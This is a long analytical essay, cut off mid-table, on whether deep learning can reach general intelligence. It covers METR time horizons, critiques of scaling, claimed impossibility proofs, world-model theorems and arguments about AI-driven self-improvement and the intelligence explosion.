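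An ability that needs several correct steps can also appear quite suddenly. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step task in 11 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it will finish it in 82 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists such emergent abilities among the phenomena that complicate scaling laws, along with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, which is why DeepMind had also checked its conclusions on such tasks.

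Loss is still useful for tracking the pace of pretraining, though it doesn't show whether a model can do a job such as running a laboratory. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published its pretraining perplexity over time in November 2026 and proposed that companies use the figure to help pace AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 gives about 6.1.

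The supply of data also limits further training. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's class, because these had already used most of the readily available data. The paper followed press reports that three leading companies had run into trouble with their next models. Its writers thought that further scaling would need new ideas, but that it was premature to declare scaling dead. Ilya Sutskever, perhaps the most prominent advocate of scaling, had said that the age of scaling was giving way to one of "wonder and discovery". Companies were turning to inference scaling, which means using more computation while the model works on a problem. Narayanan and his colleagues expected this to bring rapid but uneven gains across domains.

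### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Since loss is such a poor indicator of abilities, forecasters have come to rely on a measure from METR that compares very different tasks by how long each takes a human expert. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master any single test, so its scores cannot show a long-term trend. METR could track progress for longer by combining software tasks that take a person a few seconds with research problems that take an expert eight hours.

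METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task. From the results it fits a curve, which can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. An agent with a horizon of two hours may need only a few minutes for such a task, because the horizon measures difficulty and not the agent's working time.

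METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. The first three rows below come from that revision. The last row is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
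| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed too few for METR to tell where the model's limit lay. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

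METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

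### How far does the trend reach?

If such a trend continues, the time needed to reach a target horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings required, log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon). Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings, or about 52 months if each takes seven months and 30 if each takes four.

The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January estimates are 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. If the horizon is now 40 hours, two doublings would bring it to a working month. That would take about 7 months at the pace Faisal reports, or 14 months at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

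Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 fell well short of that, although the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days. A later forecast was too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster had given a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 soon reached 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached about a work week.

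METR fits an exponential curve because it matches the record better than a straight line does, and because METR has seen no slowdown. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, so the data cannot show where growth would level off, if it does. Steady doubling also doesn't establish that METR is measuring the right quantity, since a measure can double several times and still reach its limit well short of superintelligence.

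The choice of tasks is one reason for doubt. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Changing the set lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

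The people whose times METR used were also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knows a project would often finish much faster. So a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day.

Agents also need to be reliable, and the length of task at which an agent fails half the time is a poor guide to what anyone would entrust to it. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the formula gives 80 per cent success on tasks of 10 hours and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A project of ten consecutive tasks, each with a 50 per cent chance of success and no chance to go back, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Real agents can check their work and try again, which helps if they notice the mistake. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks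 and very short ones, but it expects a similar trend because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

### Performance at real work

Figures from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems, because they cover tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly by type of work. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

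In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

If the benchmark overstates real ability by a constant factor, the result is only a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam replies that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's real 80 per cent horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A growing factor would be a more serious problem for proponents, but four months is a short record. The 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15 per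 cent of all tasks fail because of a misunderstanding or a broken tool, an agent must succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, so how much of the gap is real depends on how well it does so. By OpenAI's own figures, success on the longer tasks at least doubled in seven months, so progress does not seem to have stalled.

Tests against other employers' standards have had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's own capabilities index. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

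The weakness may be judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has no quick success signal for such work, because it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

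METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Designing evaluations takes judgement, which present training rewards only indirectly, so results like this are close to the evidence needed to tell whether more of the same training can close the remaining gaps or a different approach is required. Judgement does seem to be improving, but this is a single kind of task with human graders, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like it to remain difficult to establish.

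### The parts that critics say are missing

Some critics think they can name what present systems lack. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 blog post from Second Thoughts, more tentatively suggests memory and continuous learning, and possibly judgement and insight. It says that all of these are debatable and that the gaps are getting harder to describe. The other common candidates are learning from few examples, a model of how the world works, and physical skill.

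**Learning after deployment.** A new employee is usually more useful after six months, having learned whom to ask, which shortcuts are safe and what went wrong last time. An agent whose weights stay fixed can keep notes, but having notes about a skill, such as riding a bicycle, is different from having the skill. Updating the weights during use would risk catastrophic forgetting and could let a mistaken or malicious user teach the model something harmful.

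Much of the apparent gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed once GPT-6 Astra had access to its own earlier reasoning. This helps within a task but gives the model no lasting skill. Developers can also train on records of past work and release a new version, so that learning takes place between versions. That may be enough for programming, which thousands of customers do in similar ways. It works less well for knowledge that only one company has, which may be one reason agents do worse at real jobs than at METR's self-contained tasks. Of the four parts, lasting learning is the easiest to confirm as missing, because anyone can see that the weights have not changed.

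**Learning from few examples.** Mitchell thought that a machine that had really learned something could use it in new contexts. LeCun made a related complaint about how much practice machines need, comparing teenage drivers with self-driving cars. His complaint is certainly true of pretraining. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 15 years hears about 110 million words, and Chinchilla trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text.

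Deep learning systems can learn quickly after pretraining, as in-context learning and GPT-6 Astra's quick progress in unfamiliar games show, but they still need enormous amounts of experience first. A developer who has the data may not care, since the training happens once for millions of users. This need for data matters where data are scarce, as in a new branch of science or a decision that a government makes once in a generation.

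**World models.** A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. A person uses one when they imagine pulling a book from the bottom of a pile, predict that the pile will fall, and decide against it. LeCun has long argued that predicting the next token does not give a system an adequate world model, and his *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes building systems around one.

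A language model predicts text, whereas LeCun's design predicts summaries of parts of a scene. One network converts each part into a list of numbers that summarises it, and another predicts the summary of a missing or future part. The summary can omit unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree in the wind. A network that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes computation on those details. To plan, the system predicts the results of possible sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

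Meta tested the idea on robots in 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. The system could then pick up and place objects in laboratories absent from its training data. The tasks were simple, but the result suggests that training on video can supply much of what a robot needs.

Language models also have some form of world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that its internal numbers encoded the positions of the pieces, and that altering those numbers changed the moves it predicted. An agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar video game must also represent, in some form, what its actions will do. It is much less clear whether such world models are good enough for the physical world.

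Even if LeCun is right, his conclusion is about language models, not deep learning as a whole. V-JEPA 2 is a set of many-layered networks trained by gradient descent. A critic who cites LeCun in support of the extrapolation premise is therefore citing an argument for training deep networks in a different way, which LeCun expects to work.

**Physical skill.** Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers play board games at an adult level and very hard to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Moravec, like Goldfeder and colleagues, attributed this difference to evolution. Mitchell also questions the assumption that intelligence can be separated from a body.

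The evidence of progress here is weaker than for the other parts, and LeCun's complaint about robots still stands. One cause is that people have written trillions of words but recorded very few movements of robot arms. This shortage looks fixable. At the rate DeepMind recorded demonstrations for Gato, a million would take less than 6,000 hours of an operator's time. Recording enough variety would be harder, since a robot wouldn't learn to fold a shirt from a million demonstrations of stacking blocks. This gap matters less for a system that designs drugs or computer chips, which can rely on human hands, than for one that is supposed to do without people.

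### When does an improvement stop being incremental?

Many researchers have sided with the critics on scaling. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of opinion at the time, but the respondents had not seen the models of 2026. They could also have understood "current approaches" differently, with some doubting only larger pretraining runs and others deep learning as a whole.

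That ambiguity has become more important. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was lead author on an influential 2020 scaling-law paper. On 4 December 2026 he wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That limit is only about 170 times what Chinchilla used, which was about 6 × 10²³ by the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token. Under the 2022 law, such an increase would lower the loss only slightly more than the increase in the worked example above. Better methods must therefore account for much of the difference between a text predictor of 2022 and an agent that completes a week's work.

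Kaplan's statement is evidence against the view that size is all that matters. Whether it also supports the critics, who said that more of the same would not be enough, depends on how different the new methods are.

| Change | What developers kept | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| More weights and more data | The whole method | Only the amounts |
| The 2022 scaling rule | The network and the prediction task | How to divide compute between weights and data |
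| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The network and gradient descent | The training signal |
| Tools and memory | The trained weights | The program around the model |
| LeCun's world models | Deep networks and gradient descent | What the network predicts |

Almost anyone would call the scaling rule an incremental algorithmic improvement, and it required no new kind of system. GPT-3 had trained on about 1.7 tokens per weight, and DeepMind recommended about 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the better division of compute between model size and data was worth as much as multiplying compute by 1.75 to 4, depending on model size.

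Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is harder to classify as training of the present kind. It lets a model discover solutions that its training text did not contain. In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin might have counted this ability as part of the complex reasoning that deep networks lacked. But developers apply the method to an ordinary pretrained model and adjust the same weights by the same kind of step, and they have used reinforcement learning with deep networks since the Atari player.

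In its strict form, the extrapolation premise is that larger networks and more data will not close the remaining gaps unless methods also change. This may well be true, but companies now change their methods too. The broader version is that no series of such changes to deep learning will close the gaps. The record since 2017 is evidence against this, because such changes have repeatedly overcome limits that critics had identified, although that does not prove they will overcome the next one.

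The dispute is useful only if each side says beforehand what would count against its view. Critics can avoid ever being wrong by calling every successful change a new technique, and proponents can do the same by counting anything with a neural network as deep learning. LeCun has come closer than most to making a testable claim. If systems that only predict tokens and learn from checkable rewards acquire a child's everyday physical competence, he will have been wrong about them. If they stall while systems built around world models succeed, he will have been right about language models, but deep learning will still have produced that competence.

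## Is there a proof that this route cannot work?

Some critics believe they have a mathematical proof that deep learning will never produce general intelligence. A proof could establish this in a way that past trends cannot. How much it would settle depends on whether it is about human-like minds, general competence or deep learning in particular.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal attempt at a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they agree that a program with a human-like mind could exist. But they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data would take an impossibly long time.

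They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ counts as human-like in that situation. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

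Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to succeed slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than this.

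A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². For an input of 100 digits, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them. A method whose running time doubles with every extra digit would need about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the engineer's problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

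The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives examples that pair a string of digits with a 0 or a 1, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 correctly every time, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to work out which. The argument then runs:

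1. Suppose there were a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each 0 or 1 as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make a misleading result unlikely.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

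This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij's team conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it seems. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

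The theorem covers every way of learning a human-like mind from behaviour, not just deep learning. Even if it were sound, it would not rule out a system that outperformed people in virtually every domain while behaving quite unlike them. It also would not cover brain emulation, which would work from the structure of a brain instead of samples of behaviour.

### Hard in general, easy in practice

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step that applies a method for learning human behaviour to examples from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The method only has to work on human behaviour, but those examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources that resemble nothing people do. The method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on these examples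 without contradiction.

The proof is valid if the method must work on examples from any such source. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have broadly accepted since the 1980s.

Problems are often hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. Suppose a shopkeeper must choose weights that add up to an exact total. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and the total is 21, repeatedly taking the largest weight that still fits gives 16, 4 and 1. This method works for any total up to 31, and with 100 weights that double like this it takes at most 100 steps. But if the weights are 7, 5 and 4 and the total is 9, the method takes the 7 and leaves a gap of 2 that no weight fills, although 5 and 4 would have worked. When the weights can be any whole numbers, however large, the problem is NP-hard and every known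 method that always works can take exponentially long, but that doesn't make the problem any harder when the weights double.

Guerzhoy makes the same point about learning. If "human behaviour" in the proof is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step looks just as valid. Yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The substitution works even for deciding whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to learn. The theorem requires the same method to also learn labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. A program that learns brightness would fail on those labels.

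Human behaviour is much more orderly than the output of a hash function. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can exploit this order if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. The network that learned ImageNet had a design well suited to natural images. Nobody has shown that a suitable bias exists for everything people do, but Guerzhoy notes that nobody has ruled one out.

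To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One might argue that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including a hash function, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the written working, the procedure may become easier to learn. If they leave it out, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. People cannot do that either, so failing at it would not make a machine less intelligent than they are.

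Van Rooij's team also argued that the real problem must be at least as hard as theirs, because theirs assumes perfect data and sets a very low pass mark. This doesn't follow, because their problem also requires the method to work on any source of examples, which makes it harder.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. The evidence on that question is empirical, and language models already choose replies a person might give far more often than they would by chance. Van Rooij's team expect this likeness to disappear under rigorous testing. If it does, the tests will show that the systems are not human-like, but not that they are incompetent.

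Even a corrected theorem would not by itself rule out human-like AI within decades. NP-hardness describes how the time needed grows as situations get longer, but it doesn't determine the time needed at any particular length. Someone would also have to show that the situations people face are long enough for this growth to matter.

### Can anyone model a brain well enough?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in detail, which in outline is:

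1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain, or at least the part of it responsible for thought, in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to predict them.
4. Therefore nobody can build human-level AI, and there will be no singularity.

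Landgrebe and Smith consider a turbulent fluid one of the simplest examples of a complex system. In their account, averaging over such a system loses essential information, and its next state depends on more than its last step or two. They also argue that approximate models are useless because their errors grow exponentially. An error of 0.1 per cent that doubled every hour would pass 100 per cent within ten hours.

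Rapaport, a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, objects that "cannot" may mean either that nobody knows how to do something or that doing it would involve a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, stricter sense, and give the halting problem as an example. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction for models of the brain. They argue that existing methods are inadequate and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that better ones will never come. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

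AI theory includes proofs about what programs can decide, but they usually don't address whether task-driven deep learning could lead to superintelligent agents. For example, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) examines when it is possible to prove that an arbitrary machine is intelligent or safely contained, not whether an intelligent machine can exist.

Rapaport also rejects the premise that engineers must emulate the brain. Emulating a system means reproducing how it works in detail, while simulating it means getting the same results by any means. A pocket calculator can give the same answers as a child doing long division without following the child's steps. Most AI researchers want this kind of result, which only has to fall within the range of human ability, not match any one person's brain. Dubhashi and Lappin, who are just as sceptical about the singularity,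 would also dispute the premise, since they wrote that AI engineers often do best by ignoring how the brain works.

Rapaport's main reply is that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. Every model leaves things out, which is what makes it usable. A hot-air balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would have far more information than one who thought about the balloon as a whole, but most of it would be a distraction. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would ask whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People manage in a complex world with very incomplete knowledge, so a machine might too.

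This also weakens the argument from growing errors. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now, because small errors in its starting data will have grown too large. But it can still produce realistic storms and dry spells. Likewise, a machine doesn't need to predict what someone will say next Tuesday to hold a sensible conversation with them. Even people who know them well can't predict that.

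Landgrebe and Smith made one claim that later evidence can test, which was that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now converse at length on almost any subject, and they learned largely from text that people had already written. They still make mistakes, so a critic could argue that they can't yet handle every conversation, but people misunderstand one another too.

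The argument is about human-level minds, and it extends to general competence only if engineers must copy the brain. Rapaport's reply defends the possibility of general AI, but not deep learning. He agreed in 2023 that neural networks might not be enough by themselves, and suggested combining them with older methods that represent common sense in explicit symbols. He compared Landgrebe and Smith to someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket might do it. Deep learning might be as inadequate as the ladder, but showing that would take a different argument.

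### What an agent must learn to reach many goals

A more modest impossibility claim is that training on tasks can teach a system tricks for passing those tasks but never an understanding of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that counts against this claim. They show that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that:

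- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- For every goal with up to n steps, including goals that offer a choice between sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

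Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 80 per cent of the time, and the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate. The estimate of the door-opening probability will be within about 0.08 of the true value if the agent can handle goals of up to 51 steps, and within about 0.008 if it can handle goals of up to 5,001 steps.

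In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. For example, before pressing the button ten times, the agent must commit to either "the door opens at most r times" or "the door opens more than r times". The better bet is "more than 7" when r is 7, with a 68 per cent chance of coming true, and "at most 8" when r is 8, with a 62 per cent chance. A perfect agent will therefore switch bets between 7 and 8, and the observer can infer that the door opens about 80 per cent of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for other states and actions gives a model of the whole environment.

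The result applies only to agents that plan several steps ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimizing only for the immediate result of its next action needs no model of the world. It can always press the button that is more likely to work without knowing whether that button works 60 or 90 per cent of the time. So critics may well be right that a system trained only on one-step tasks has no model of the world.

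Richens's team tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence. The team still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

If understanding means being able to predict what different actions would lead to, then an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks must have the information needed for understanding. The theorem is about general competence, and it applies to any agent that meets its assumptions, whether or not the agent is human-like or uses deep learning. But it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, and it doesn't address whether the agent is conscious or has something at stake, as the argument from organisms requires. It also takes the agent's goals as given, so it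 doesn't answer Hill's question about where goals come from.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that "world model" has several meanings. In the theorem, it means the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes, which can be implicit in an agent's choices. The theorem therefore does not settle whether engineers should build in a world model, as LeCun proposes, or let training produce one.

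The conclusion also covers only what a sufficiently general agent must have learned, and doesn't establish whether deep learning will produce one. Real environments are rarely fully visible, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents.

The model can also have serious gaps. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand attempts, the formula allows an agent that handles 51-step goals an error of about 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability, so the agent might never have learned that the accident can happen. The agent also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. A robot might learn that a warning light and a hot engine always go together, which would be enough for new tasks on the same machine.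 But if someone disconnected the light, the robot would need to know that the heat had turned it on.

Richens's team conclude from the theorem that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and critics can use this conclusion. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, an agent has no guarantee of success at long tasks and will have to learn some of what it needs by acting and waiting for the results.

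## Could AI systems take over the work of improving AI?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that build better machines. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in 2017 that the deep learning algorithms of the time did not improve themselves in this way. A year earlier, the computer scientist Toby Walsh had given reasons to expect this to remain true.

### Doing a task and getting better at learning

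In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) distinguishes the intelligence to do a task from the ability to improve that intelligence. Training on speech makes a network better at recognising speech, but no better at designing training algorithms. Walsh wrote that deep learning had advanced through larger data sets, larger networks and people's hard work on the algorithms, and that "the deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves."

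Chalmers expected that people could soon improve any learning algorithm that produced a human-level AI. Walsh replied that learning algorithms often stop getting better at a task, however much people tune them. Similarly, people find it much easier to get better at a particular skill than at learning in general, and raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago.

Walsh made this argument against an intelligence explosion. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it themselves.

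The distinction between doing a task and improving oneself is sound, but how much it matters depends on the task. Recognising speech contributes nothing to the design of learning algorithms, but writing the code for a training run, choosing its settings and interpreting the results are tasks that make up much of AI research. A system that can do them needs no separate talent for self-improvement. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because engineers routinely redesign and retrain networks, which nobody can do with a brain. Nor does a network have to improve itself, since it can help build a better successor.

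### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may come close to human intelligence and asks whether its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity. He points out that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and wants correspondingly strong evidence for them. He notes that a well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

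Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's Law rose eighteenfold. AI systems doing research might be cleverer than humans or have better memories, but Thorstad replies that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, not from the abilities of the researchers.

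Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. It also faces physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove.

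Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

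The argument from ratings is weaker than the others. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Walsh notes more generally that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Physical limits exist, but they prevent superintelligence only if they lie close to the human level. Walsh sees no reason to think they do, and little reason to think they lie far above it.

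Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the positive case for explosive growth. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

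Bostrom models the rate of improvement in AI as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. His model produces an intelligence explosion because he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this assumption with Moore's Law, supposing that roughly constant effort had kept capacity doubling. That supposition was wrong, because the effort rose eighteenfold.

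### How much harder can ideas get before progress slows?

Progress can keep its pace even as new ideas get harder to find, because the number of researchers can grow too. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a model in 2025 that compares the two effects.

The model concerns software efficiency, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires total past effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The next doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the last. But suppose AI now does all the research. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor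 of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold each time while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
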